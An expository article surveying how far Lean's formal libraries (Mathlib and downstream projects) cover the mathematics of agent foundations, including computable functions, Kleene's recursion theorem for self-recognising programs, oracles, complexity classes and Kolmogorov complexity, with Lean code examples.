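# How far Lean's libraries cover the mathematics of agent foundations

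## What a formal library contributes to a machine proof

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses computability, logic, probability and game theory to prove theorems about idealised reasoners and decision-makers. The proof assistant Lean lets a computer check proofs step by step, and AI systems now write Lean proofs at research level. According to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Such work starts from a library, and mathematicians have spent years adding the basic definitions of number theory to Lean's, so a machine can start on a conjecture about primes immediately. Before it can start on a conjecture about an agent that predicts its environment, someone has to write Lean definitions of agent, environment and prediction.

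### One theorem in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a tool for writing mathematics that a machine can check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, introduces it with the fact that the square of an odd number is odd. A version of that theorem looks like this:

```lean
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1

theorem isOdd_square (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m) := by
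  sorry
```

The first line is a definition: a natural number m is odd if some j satisfies m = 2j + 1. The next line states the claim. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof; Lean compiles the file and prints a warning. To finish the job, an author (human or machine) replaces `sorry` with a proof:

```lean
  intro ⟨j, h⟩
  exact ⟨2 * j * j + 2 * j, by rw [h]; grind⟩
```

If m is odd, then m = 2j + 1 for some j, so m² = 4j² + 4j + 1 = 2(2j² + 2j) + 1, which is also odd. The author supplies the number 2j² + 2j, and `grind`, one of Lean's automatic proof procedures, does the algebra. Lean then turns the text into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. The kernel would reject a proof that used j = 2 to show that 3 is odd, because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

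Lean suits proofs by AI because a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the kernel is software and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for a bug that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean now ships with several independently written kernels, and a cautious user checks proofs with more than one.

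A `sorry` can also be in a lemma that the theorem relies on. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the gap is easy to find. The list also includes any claim that was declared an axiom instead of being proved. A development is complete if it contains no `sorry` and its theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### Defining, stating, proving

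Those few lines define the objects, state the claim, and prove it. The kernel guarantees only that the proof is correct. If the author had typed 2 * j in the definition and left out the + 1, the theorem would still be true and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would be about even numbers, under a misleading name. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author meant. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as its informal original, and judging this still takes a reader who understands both.

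An AI prover, in the narrow sense of a system that writes proofs for Lean to check, performs only the last task. Without the definition in the example, `IsOdd` is an unknown name, so Lean reports an error at the theorem and the prover has no statement to prove or disprove. Defining `IsOdd` as `sorry` removes the error but leaves `IsOdd` with no known properties, and a theorem about it has no content unless other lemmas specify what it means.

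The repair takes one line for odd numbers, but research definitions rest on other definitions, often many layers of them. In February 2026 Mathlib's developers argued about how deep the layers go, in a discussion that Commelin (2026) began with *O(1000) definitions for Annals*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gave the example of "cuspidal automorphic representation", a term in the statement of a recent theorem. Defining it in Lean requires automorphic representations, which require automorphic forms, which require reductive groups, which require unipotent subgroups, and so on.

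Buzzard's group went through about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* and noted which definitions Mathlib lacked. He estimated that fewer than 1,000 key definitions for modern mathematics were missing, and his list included Markov chains. Several colleagues thought this estimate was far too low. Joseph Myers guessed 10,000 or more, and Robin Carlier thought that a single entry on the list would require at least a hundred intermediate definitions.

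Infrastructure means definitions together with the basic lemmas that make them usable. In the same discussion, David Holmes said he defined an abelian scheme, a geometric object with a group structure, with little trouble, but then struggled to prove that the group is commutative, which textbooks treat as a basic fact. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the idea of a proof is clear but a routine fact is missing, so the user has to rebuild it through a long chain of small steps. In one of its examples, from reinforcement learning, a single line about conditional expectation grew into a large formal development.

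*Formal Conjectures* (2026) shows what happens when the infrastructure already exists. A team led from Google DeepMind maintains this collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. The collection contained a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem before anyone had solved it. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced equations can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used that statement with only superficial changes, so nobody could suspect the company of choosing a convenient wording. But to state its problems, the team had to write 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked, and it admits that Mathlib's coverage still biases which problems it can include.

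### Mathlib and the libraries built on it

Mathlib is the general mathematics library that Lean's users maintain together. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 2.36 million lines and 254,173 declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) in November 2026. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gave larger figures in August, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, because it included the many that Lean generates automatically. Mathlib's contributors deliberately keep it as one library whose parts all fit together, because any part of mathematics might be useful to any other. They make its definitions as general as they can.

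Human maintainers preserve this unity by reviewing contributions. Rothgang counts 770 contributors but only 28 maintainers who can accept their work. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) reports that at least two maintainers must review each submission, that they usually keep to their own areas of interest, and that AI-assisted projects have recently sent them a large volume of material. A definition of a self-referential agent would therefore need two maintainers interested enough to review it.

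Much new work therefore stays in downstream libraries, which are separate Lean projects, some of them large, that import Mathlib and add to it. Tau Ceti is a general library that AI systems write and maintain, following plans that people direct and review. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive that gathers finished projects from elsewhere, including a development of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic, and keeps them compiling. EconLib, which the company Axiom announced in June 2026, formalizes economic theory.

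| Library | Contents | Written by | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | general mathematics | people | 2,358,000 |
| CSLib | computer science | people | 49,000 |
| PhysLib | physics | people | 207,000 |
| Tau Ceti | general mathematics | AI | 6,500,000 |
| CSLib Frontier | computer science, on top of CSLib | AI | 1,836,000 |
| Atlas | mathematics textbooks | AI | 1,805,000 |
| FormalFrontier | 44 linked libraries | AI | 713,000 |
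| Lean Pool | collected projects | people and AI | 3,228,000 |

The Lean Pool figure comes from the archive itself and dates from September 2026. The other figures come from Asher and Pellegrino, who call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI system drafted some of it.

Line counts make the AI-written libraries look more useful than they are. Asher and Pellegrino found that 14 to 37% of the declarations in these libraries are private, so no other file can use them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-written ones. The AI-written libraries also register far fewer instances, the declarations that let Lean apply a general theorem to a particular structure automatically. Some of the gap may come from age, since contributors have been tidying Mathlib for years. Whatever the cause, a definition in a downstream library can be awkward to build on.

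### Four degrees of coverage

A piece of mathematics is *in Mathlib* if anyone with a current copy of Lean can import it and combine it with the rest of the library. This is the best case for a prover, since AI systems have been trained on a great deal of Mathlib.

It is *downstream* if Mathlib lacks it but some maintained library has it. The prover can still import it, but the user then depends on that library being updated as Mathlib changes. Two downstream libraries may also define the same thing in incompatible ways, a problem Rothgang warns of within Lean Pool. Moving a downstream definition into Mathlib can take a long time. In the discussion about missing definitions, Joël Riou offered to produce one for higher algebraic K-groups within hours, but added that getting it into Mathlib might take much longer. Unmaintained Lean code does not count as downstream, because somebody has to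 repair it before anyone can import it.

A piece of mathematics is *in another proof assistant only* if people have formalized it in a system such as Isabelle or Mizar, which both have large libraries, but not in Lean. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) notes that about half the articles in Isabelle's archive analyse or verify particular algorithms, which is close to some of agent foundations. Lean's kernel cannot read proofs from these other systems, so a person or an AI system has to write the Lean version from scratch. They can use the existing proofs as a plan, since those show that a formalization is possible and which definitions worked.

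If a concept is *nowhere* in the libraries, the author has to formalize it from papers. This is hard because papers leave out edge cases and conventions that Lean requires. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) had five current AI models write definitions for eight theories, including Markov chain mixing and the price of anarchy in games, and checked whether later theorems could be stated using those definitions. Working from the textbook wording, the models produced a set of definitions that worked for every later statement only 25 to 50% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers first rewrote the textbook definitions to make every hypothesis explicit, the average rose from 40% to 77.5%.

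### The mathematics of agent foundations

Agent foundations took shape in the 2010s around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers worried about AI systems far more capable than people, and thought that a rigorous argument for such a system's safety would require knowing what good reasoning and good decisions look like for it. Standard decision theory is of limited help because it places the agent outside the world it acts on and assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real AI system is a program inside the world, has limited time to think, and may have to deal with copies of itself.

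The field is still small and loosely defined. One applicant on the funding site Manifund wants to formalize the mathematics of AI safety in Lean. The applicant's candidates are the work of John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the nonprofit LawZero, along with two older MIRI ideas, logical induction and the quantilizer. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one.

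Theorems in this area involve a fairly short list of objects. Some of these are programs that read programs. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players submit programs that can see each other's source code. In this equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates exactly when the other's code is identical to its own.

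Cooperation that depends on matching code letter by letter is fragile. *Proofs about proofs* allow a sturdier method, in which each program cooperates if it can find a proof that the other will. Mihály Bárász and colleagues showed in 2014 that two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, provided that nothing limits their search for proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

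*Universal priors* belong to the theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by mixing the forecasts of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. He proved that if a computable probability law generates the sequence, this predictor's expected squared errors have a finite sum, however long the sequence runs. The bound on that sum grows with the length of the shortest program for the law.

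An agent that acts as well as predicts produces a *history*, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues studied an agent that samples a hypothesis about its environment from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then samples again. The agent's expected performance approaches the best possible in any environment from a countable class that its prior covers.

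"Best possible" refers to *values*, the expected sums of future reward. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, it is optimal under most reward functions to move toward states that leave more options available.

Theorems about several agents concern *equilibria*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2016 that agents using Thompson sampling, placed together in an unknown computable environment, come to play something arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. To state this theorem, a library must cover all of computability, priors, histories, values and equilibria.

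### The bottleneck claim and its rivals

Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, hold that most current mathematical research cannot be formalized in Lean without prohibitively slow preparatory work. For agent foundations one can make a sharper claim:

*For most agent-foundations conjectures that someone has already stated precisely in ordinary mathematics, the main obstacle to a machine-checked proof or disproof in December 2026 is that Lean's libraries lack the necessary definitions and basic lemmas. If somebody supplied them, existing provers would settle a substantial share of those conjectures.*

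The second sentence is the most likely to be wrong, because it predicts that a prover would succeed if the library had the missing definition. One can show that the definition is missing by searching for it.

Even with good libraries, provers may be too weak, and the libraries would then only make it clear that neither humans nor machines can find the proofs. *Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of how often provers succeed when the libraries are good, because over half of its problems come from number theory and combinatorics, which Mathlib covers well. Early runs on a modest budget solved none of a fixed set of 100 open problems. The maintainers have since moved 17 of the 100 to the solved list, 13 of them with formal proofs, though three had already been solved in the literature.

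The trouble may instead be that provers work well but are given unfaithful statements, which don't express what the researchers meant. *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 such statements, and an audit of 100 of its benchmark problems found 14 unfaithful, four of which could not have been proved as written. This explanation is hard to separate from the bottleneck claim, because an author who finds no definition in the library has to write one and may get its meaning wrong.

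There may also be too little to prove. The Manifund applicant concedes that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, since much of the difficulty is in turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones.

Suppose a complete and well-made Lean library for agent foundations appeared tomorrow. If the lack of a library is the bottleneck, proofs and disproofs of known conjectures would follow within months. If provers are too weak, the conjectures could be stated in Lean but would stay open. If faithfulness is the problem, provers would produce proofs, but specialists would keep finding that the formal statements don't match the intended conjectures. And if the field lacks precise conjectures, provers would soon settle the few it has.

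## Turing machines, computable functions and self-reference

An agent that reads another agent's source code is a program whose input is a program. Stating a theorem about such agents in Lean requires a definition of "program", a function that runs programs, and a way for a program to refer to its own text. Mathlib has all three. Mario Carneiro wrote the original code for Mathlib, and *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) describes it.

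Mathematicians have several equivalent definitions of a computable function, and textbooks usually use Turing machines. Carneiro avoided them because a proof about a Turing machine has to keep track of where every number, pair and list sits on the machine's tape. The lambda calculus, in which programs are expressions that are run by simplifying them, needs lemmas about substitution. He chose Kleene's recursive functions, which act on natural numbers directly, and hoped to show that they give the easiest way to construct a universal program, one that can run any other.

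His files come to about 3,300 lines. A team using the proof assistant Rocq wrote some 19,000 lines on Turing machines. According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026), the team then judged Turing machines an infeasible model for formalizing any result in computability or complexity theory.

### How Mathlib represents programs

Lean's logic only allows functions that finish, so Mathlib represents a computation on natural numbers that may run forever as a partial function, written `ℕ →. ℕ`. A partial function assigns to each input a proposition and a function that turns any proof of that proposition into a number. For example, a search for a number whose square is the input returns 3 when given 9 but runs forever when given 10. The proposition in this case is that the input is a perfect square. It is false for 10, so there is no proof and therefore no number.

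The *primitive recursive functions* are built from the constant zero, the successor function n + 1 and the two functions that extract the parts of a pair, using pairing, composition and loops whose length is known in advance. Each pair is encoded as a number, for example (2, 3) as 11, so every function takes a single number as its input. Primitive recursive functions always halt. Adding unbounded search, as in the square-root example, gives the *partial recursive functions*, which are the functions that some program computes, possibly without halting on every input. In Mathlib, such a function is `Computable` if it always halts.

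Applying this to lists, game moves or other programs requires numbering them, and the choice of numbering matters. If the programs that halt had even numbers and the rest had odd numbers, a computer could solve the halting problem by checking whether a program's number is even. Mathlib therefore attaches one fixed numbering to each type. It uses typeclasses, which Lean uses to look up facts about a type, so a user who has numbered two types automatically gets the numbering of their pairs. The `Primcodable` class also requires that decoding a number and encoding the result again be primitive recursive.

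Programs are one more type with a numbering. In condensed form, the definition is:

```lean
inductive Code
  | zero | succ | left | right
  | pair (p q : Code)
  | comp (p q : Code)
  | prec (p q : Code)
  | rfind' (p : Code)
```

The first four are complete programs, and the others build a new program from one or two existing ones. `prec` is recursion and `rfind'` is search. The program `comp succ succ` applies the successor twice, so it adds 2. It is program 17 in the paper's numbering.

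The function `eval` runs a program on an input. According to Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions*, a function is partial recursive if and only if it is `eval` of some program. To show that `eval` is itself partial recursive, Carneiro defined a second function, `evaln`, which also takes a bound k and always finishes, returning either the program's output or a failure. If the program halts, `evaln` returns its output for some large enough k, so a universal program can try k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it gets that output.

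An agent that simulates its opponent with limited effort could use `evaln`, which takes a bound `k` and fails if a number greater than or equal to `k` occurs during the computation. The bound therefore doesn't measure running time.

### A program that recognises itself

In Tennenholtz's equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates exactly when the other player's code matches its own. To make this comparison, the program seems to need a complete copy of its own code, but no text can contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else.

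Kleene's second recursion theorem gets around this. Suppose r(c, n) is any partial recursive rule that takes a program c and an input n. Then there is a program c that returns r(c, n) on every input n. An author can therefore write the rule as if the program had access to its own source code. Mathlib's name for the theorem is `Nat.Partrec.Code.fixed_point₂`. For the self-recognising player, the rule returns 1 (cooperate) if the input is c's own number and 0 (defect) otherwise:

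```lean
open Nat.Partrec

def rule : Code → ℕ →. ℕ := fun c n =>
  Part.some (if n = Encodable.encode c then 1 else 0)

theorem exists_player (h : Partrec₂ rule) :
    ∃ c : Code, c.eval = rule c :=
  Code.fixed_point₂ h
```

The proof takes one line because the library already contains the hard part. The remaining work is to prove the assumption `h`, that the rule is partial recursive. Textbook writers would call this obvious, since a computer can compare two numbers, but Lean requires a proof. That proof is easy, but research papers contain many such steps. In *Formal marginalia in computability theory*, Kjos-Hanssen (2024) writes that full formalization is laborious because the field relies heavily on Church's thesis, the principle that any procedure one can clearly carry out is computable.

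The theorem's proof uses programs that take their own numbers as input, where #p is the number of a program p. The first step is to show that for any computable f that turns programs into programs, some program c behaves exactly like f(c).

1. Let G be a program with two inputs, x and y. It runs program number x on the input x, treats the output as the number of a new program, and runs that program on y.
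2. Mathlib's function `curry` fixes a program's first input. Let P be a program that takes x and outputs the number of f(curry(G, x)).
3. Set c = curry(G, #P). On input y, this c runs P on #P, which gives the number of f(curry(G, #P)), and that is f(c). It then runs f(c) on y.

So c and f(c) give the same result on every input. To get the version with a rule, let R be a program for r and take f(c) = curry(R, #c). The resulting c returns r(c, n) on input n.

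Two copies of the self-recognising player c cooperate, because each receives its own number. Let d be `comp c (pair left right)`. Since `pair left right` unpacks a number and repacks it unchanged, d gives the same output as c on every input, but it has a different number. When c and d play each other, d receives #c and cooperates, while c receives #d and defects. This fragility leads theorists to programs that search for proofs about each other.

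A player could instead run its opponent on the player's source code and return the same move, which is the rule r(c, n) = eval(program n, #c). The rule is partial recursive, so the theorem gives a program that follows it. That program never halts against a copy of itself, because each run would have to contain a complete simulation of itself. Replacing `eval` with `evaln` and adding a default move for failures gives a player that always returns a move.

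Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as cooperating with everyone. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide from source code whether any given program has it. The proof again uses self-reference. If a decision procedure existed, the recursion theorem would give a program that runs the procedure on its own source code and then behaves like a program with the opposite verdict. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* contains this theorem and derives the undecidability of halting from it.

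An author has to check that the property depends only on what the program computes. "Cooperates with a copy of itself" does not, because two programs c and d can compute the same function even though c cooperates with its copy and d defects against its own.

The library is less convenient for formalizing agents that rewrite other agents. In *Oracle Computability Theory*, Park (January 2026) complained that Mathlib's proofs that operations on functions are primitive recursive often hide the programs they build. One then has to repeat the construction to show that the corresponding operation on *programs* is computable. Carneiro replied that most of the library already avoids this, and that the early examples don't because they come before the definition of `Code`.

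### The link to Turing machines

Mathlib's *Turing machines* defines a basic machine, TM0, and two richer machine languages, TM1 and TM2. Mathlib's *Modelling partial recursive functions using Turing machines* translates every partial recursive function into a TM2 machine. The first version used infinitely many internal states, but a true Turing machine has only finitely many. A later commit, *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness*, supplied the missing finiteness proof. A downstream file, *Partrec Code → TM0 Assembly*, continues the translation to a finite TM0 machine. An author can therefore define an agent as a `Code` and still get a theorem about an ordinary Turing machine.

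Isabelle's universal Turing machine, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs (2019) based on a 2013 paper, starts from machines instead and follows a textbook by Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey. It compiles recursive functions into abacus machines, which are simple devices with counters, and then compiles those into Turing machines. In 2022, Franz Regensburger added definitions of Turing decidability and reducibility and a stronger theorem on the halting problem, mainly to make the entry accessible to students. Carneiro notes that this development is much longer than his, though he thinks direct comparisons are misleading. Lean already has the halting problem and a universal program, so a Lean author would mainly use the entry as a plan for proofs about particular machines.

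### Oracles

Some idealised agents are deliberately uncomputable. Theorists describe them with an oracle, a black box that answers questions no program can answer. Mathlib's *Oracle computability* defines `RecursiveIn O f` to mean that one can build f as before, with the functions in O added to the starting functions. Mathlib's *Turing degrees* defines f as reducible to g if f is recursive in g, and groups functions that reduce to each other into degrees.

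Mathlib's name `TuringDegree` is misleading. The usual Turing degrees contain only total functions, because a standard oracle answers every query, but Mathlib's definition also allows partial functions. Park pointed out in February 2026 that this gives a different structure. Tanner Duve, who also works on oracle computability in Lean, agreed and suggested renaming the general notion. Carneiro preferred to keep the definitions and let users restrict them to total functions. The definition still used partial functions in June. Proving or disproving a conjecture about `TuringDegree` could therefore settle a different question from the one in the literature.

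Mathlib's oracle file has no codes for programs that call an oracle, so the recursion-theorem construction doesn't carry over directly. *Foundations of Algorithmic Randomness and Computability*, by Duve and Roth, supplies these codes in code that builds on Mathlib. It adds an oracle call to the list of program constructors, numbers the resulting programs, and proves that every function recursive in the oracle has a code. It also defines the jump of f. In textbooks, the jump is the halting problem for programs with access to f, and it is strictly harder than f.

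Their Lean definition of the jump of f is a function that takes a number n, runs program n on the input n with oracle f, and returns the output. Duve and Roth note that the domain of this function is the halting problem. The function itself can be computed from f by running the program, so "the jump of f does not reduce to f" is false for it under Mathlib's reducibility. The textbook theorem has to be stated for the total function that returns whether n is in the domain.

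Repeated jumps lead to the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many alternations of "for all" and "there exists" they need in front of a computable test. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter used it to measure how far from computable AIXI is, an idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff's predictor. Stating their results in Lean requires the hierarchy. Duve's *Oracle Computability and Turing Degrees in Lean* defines it downstream through jumps, but lists basic theorems about the jump as work in progress. *The Kleene-Post and Post's Theorem in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, by Forster, Kirst and Mück, proves Post's theorem, which links the hierarchy to halting problems with oracles, and the Kleene-Post theorem, which shows that some degrees are incomparable. These proofs are in the type theory behind Rocq, so Lean can't import them, but Park has proved the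 Kleene-Post theorem downstream in Lean.

A function is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. For example, the halting problem is limit computable because a program can guess "no" until the given program halts and "yes" from then on. Mathlib's oracle and degree files don't define limit computability. Zeng's thesis at Saarland University develops it in type theory, including the limit lemma, which connects it to the jump.

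The gap affects reflective oracles, which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used in their 2016 theorem about agents in an unknown environment. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of randomised programs that can call the same oracle. It may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, which avoids the usual paradoxes. The 2016 paper shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Stating that result in Lean requires programs that can flip coins and call an oracle whose answers may be random. `RecursiveIn` has neither coin flips nor random answers.

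Probabilities and expected rewards raise a further problem because they are real numbers. Mathlib's `Computable` applies only to types whose elements can be encoded as natural numbers, which rules out the reals. An author can use approximations instead, calling a function f with values between 0 and 1 computable if some computable g satisfies |f(n) − g(n, k)/2ᵏ| ≤ 1/2ᵏ for all n and k. For the constant 1/3, g(n, k) can be 2ᵏ/3 rounded down. This definition fits on one line, but using it requires lemmas about sums, products and limits. Formalising a computable agent that maximises expected reward depends on these lemmas.

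### Time limits

A bounded reasoner is an agent with limited time to think, so a theorem about one has to account for the number of steps it takes. Carneiro's framework was never meant for counting steps. His numbering of lists grows faster than exponentially with the length of the list, so writing down an input could by itself use up any reasonable time limit. Mathlib's *Computable functions* separately defines polynomial time, using machines with several stacks, but the identity is the only function proved there to be polynomial-time.

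*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans for a library of the same name, a computer-science counterpart to Mathlib with deterministic, probabilistic and quantum Turing machines and the standard complexity classes. It also describes a lightweight way to count steps, in which the programmer marks each operation that takes time. This method can prove that merge sort makes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons on a list of n items. However, the programmer can put the marks in the wrong place, and the method can't directly show that no algorithm is faster than some bound.

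Proving such theorems requires an explicit machine. CSLib's *Single-Tape Turing Machines* defines polynomial-time functions and proves that the composition of two such functions is also polynomial-time. In May, crei's *feat(Computability): Abstract machine model* (2026) proposed a common interface for different machine models, on which others could later define randomness and oracles. According to Senellart and Gnatenko, the August release of CSLib still defined no complexity classes, and neither did Mathlib.

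The largest Lean library of this kind with an explicit clock is Complexitylib, a downstream project written by people and AI coding assistants together. The August revision that Senellart and Gnatenko examined had 29 complexity classes and the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete. By October its main results also included the PCP theorem, a central result on checking proofs by reading only a few randomly chosen bits of them. The project reports that no declaration depends on `sorry` or an extra axiom. It also proves that its class P agrees with CSLib's notion of polynomial time, so a user can move some results between the libraries.

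Senellart and Gnatenko's own library defines each complexity class by the logical sentences that describe its problems, without using machines. It uses about 6,300 lines of its own code for Cook–Levin, compared with 29,700 in Complexitylib, and has 73 completeness theorems. However, it doesn't define running times, so it can't express "this agent answers within n² steps". Complexitylib is therefore a better choice for work on bounded reasoners.

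Logical induction, a topic in agent foundations, uses much of this material. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues defined it in 2016 by imagining traders who bet on mathematical statements at prices set by the reasoner's current probabilities. The reasoner meets their criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. Stating this criterion requires a definition of polynomial time, and the algorithm that satisfies it must also list all such traders and run each under a time limit. Complexitylib has the main ingredient for that algorithm, a single machine that simulates every other machine with only a polynomial slowdown.

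A time-limited version of the self-recognising player needs a recursion theorem that bounds the time a program needs to use its own source code. Mathlib's recursion theorem doesn't bound running time, and Complexitylib's list of main results doesn't include such a theorem for its machines. The universal machine is a natural starting point for proving one.

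## Kolmogorov complexity and universal prediction

Solomonoff's predictor mixes the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Stating a theorem about it in Lean requires a definition of program length, a way to turn lengths into weights, and a notion of probability that allows for programs that stop producing output. A downstream library built on Mathlib's partial recursive functions now has all three.

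### Plain complexity and its basic theorems

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory* (Lauermann, 2021) says that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

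To make this exact, fix a *decompressor* D, a partial recursive function from bit strings to bit strings. If D(p) = x, then p is a description of x. The *plain complexity* of x is the length of its shortest description. One way to write this in Lean is:

```lean
noncomputable def plainC (D : List Bool →. List Bool)
    (x : List Bool) : ENat :=
  ⨅ (p : List Bool) (_ : x ∈ D p), (p.length : ENat)
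```

The symbol `⨅` denotes the smallest length among all descriptions p of x. `ENat` is the natural numbers with infinity added, and a string that D never outputs has infinite complexity.

The value depends on D, which plays the part of a programming language. As Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recall, Kolmogorov noted that some languages are optimal. An optimal language gives complexities that exceed those of any other language by at most a constant. This is the *invariance theorem*, and its proof uses an interpreter. For every decompressor V, a universal decompressor U has a fixed string q such that U(qp) = V(p) for every p, as Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, puts it. If p is the shortest description of x for V, then qp is a description of x for U, so

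C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |q|.

U has to find where q ends and p begins. It can if q contains each bit of V's program number twice, followed by 01. For program number 20, which is 10100 in binary, q is 110011000001. Switching from V to U then adds at most these 12 bits to the complexity of x, however long x is.

The constant can still matter a great deal, because for any one string, two universal machines can give complexities that are arbitrarily far apart (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). Anyone stating a conjecture about an agent with a universal prior therefore has to specify whether it concerns every universal machine or only some.

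Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1,

and each program outputs at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^k can have a description more than k bits shorter than itself. With k = 10, that is under 1 in 1,024. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, at most 1,023 compress by more than 10 bits.

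No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and output the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. That program would need about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed amount for the search, so it would describe the string in fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. If the fixed part is too long for this, a larger number gives the same contradiction. This is a version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words".

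### Prefix complexity

To build a prior, one would like to give each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), so that each extra bit halves the weight. If every string can be a program, the weights have an infinite sum, because the 2^n strings of length n contribute a total of 1 for each n. Requiring the set of programs to be *prefix-free*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, makes the sum finite. The *prefix complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x under an optimal machine whose programs form a prefix-free set.

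*Kraft's Inequality and its Converse* proves that the weights 2^(−|p|) of the programs p in a prefix-free set sum to at most 1. Each program p corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p, which form an interval of length 2^(−|p|). If no program is a prefix of another, the intervals don't overlap, so their lengths sum to at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10 and 110 have total weight 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

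Suppose a universal prefix-free machine runs a program chosen by coin flips. The coding theorem, which *The Coding Theorem* proves in detail, states that the machine outputs x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) by itself, so all the programs for x together contribute at most a constant multiple of that.

### The HOL4 and Coq formalizations

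People formalized some of this theory in other proof assistants first. In the earliest such project, *On the Formalisation of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Catt and Norrish (2021) used HOL4 to prove the invariance theorem, uncomputability, Kraft's inequality and several inequalities between complexities. They described such work as key to proving results in Universal Artificial Intelligence, Marcus Hutter's theory of the idealised agent AIXI, but their listed results don't include a predictor or an agent.

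Lauermann's bachelor's thesis of the same year was the first treatment in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Lauermann used no model of computation, whereas Catt and Norrish had used the lambda calculus and recursive functions. In his *synthetic* approach, the logic is weak enough that one can consistently treat every function on the natural numbers as computable, so there is no need to prove each function computable separately. *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq* (Forster, Kunze and Lauermann, 2022) developed this into a fully constructive account that assumes a universal function without building one. Trucchi, Kirst and Forster set out to extend it to infinite sequences in *Exploring randomness computably* (2025). They call a sequence random if, for some constant c, its first n bits have prefix complexity above n − c for every n.

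Proofs that use Mathlib can't take the synthetic shortcut of assuming as an axiom that all functions are computable. The axiom would contradict Mathlib's classical logic, in which a function that decides the halting problem exists even though no program computes it. Lean proofs therefore have to show that each construction is partial recursive.

### Milovanov's library

Alexey Milovanov did that work on top of Carneiro's files. *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (Milovanov, 2026), announced on 23 February 2026, listed a universal decompressor, the invariance theorem, the existence of incompressible strings and the uncomputability of plain complexity. Milovanov had also proved that C(x) ≤ |x| + c, since a program can contain x verbatim, and that C(f(x)) ≤ C(x) + c for any computable f, where c depends on f. At that point the Lean library roughly matched the HOL4 one and still lacked Kraft's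 inequality.

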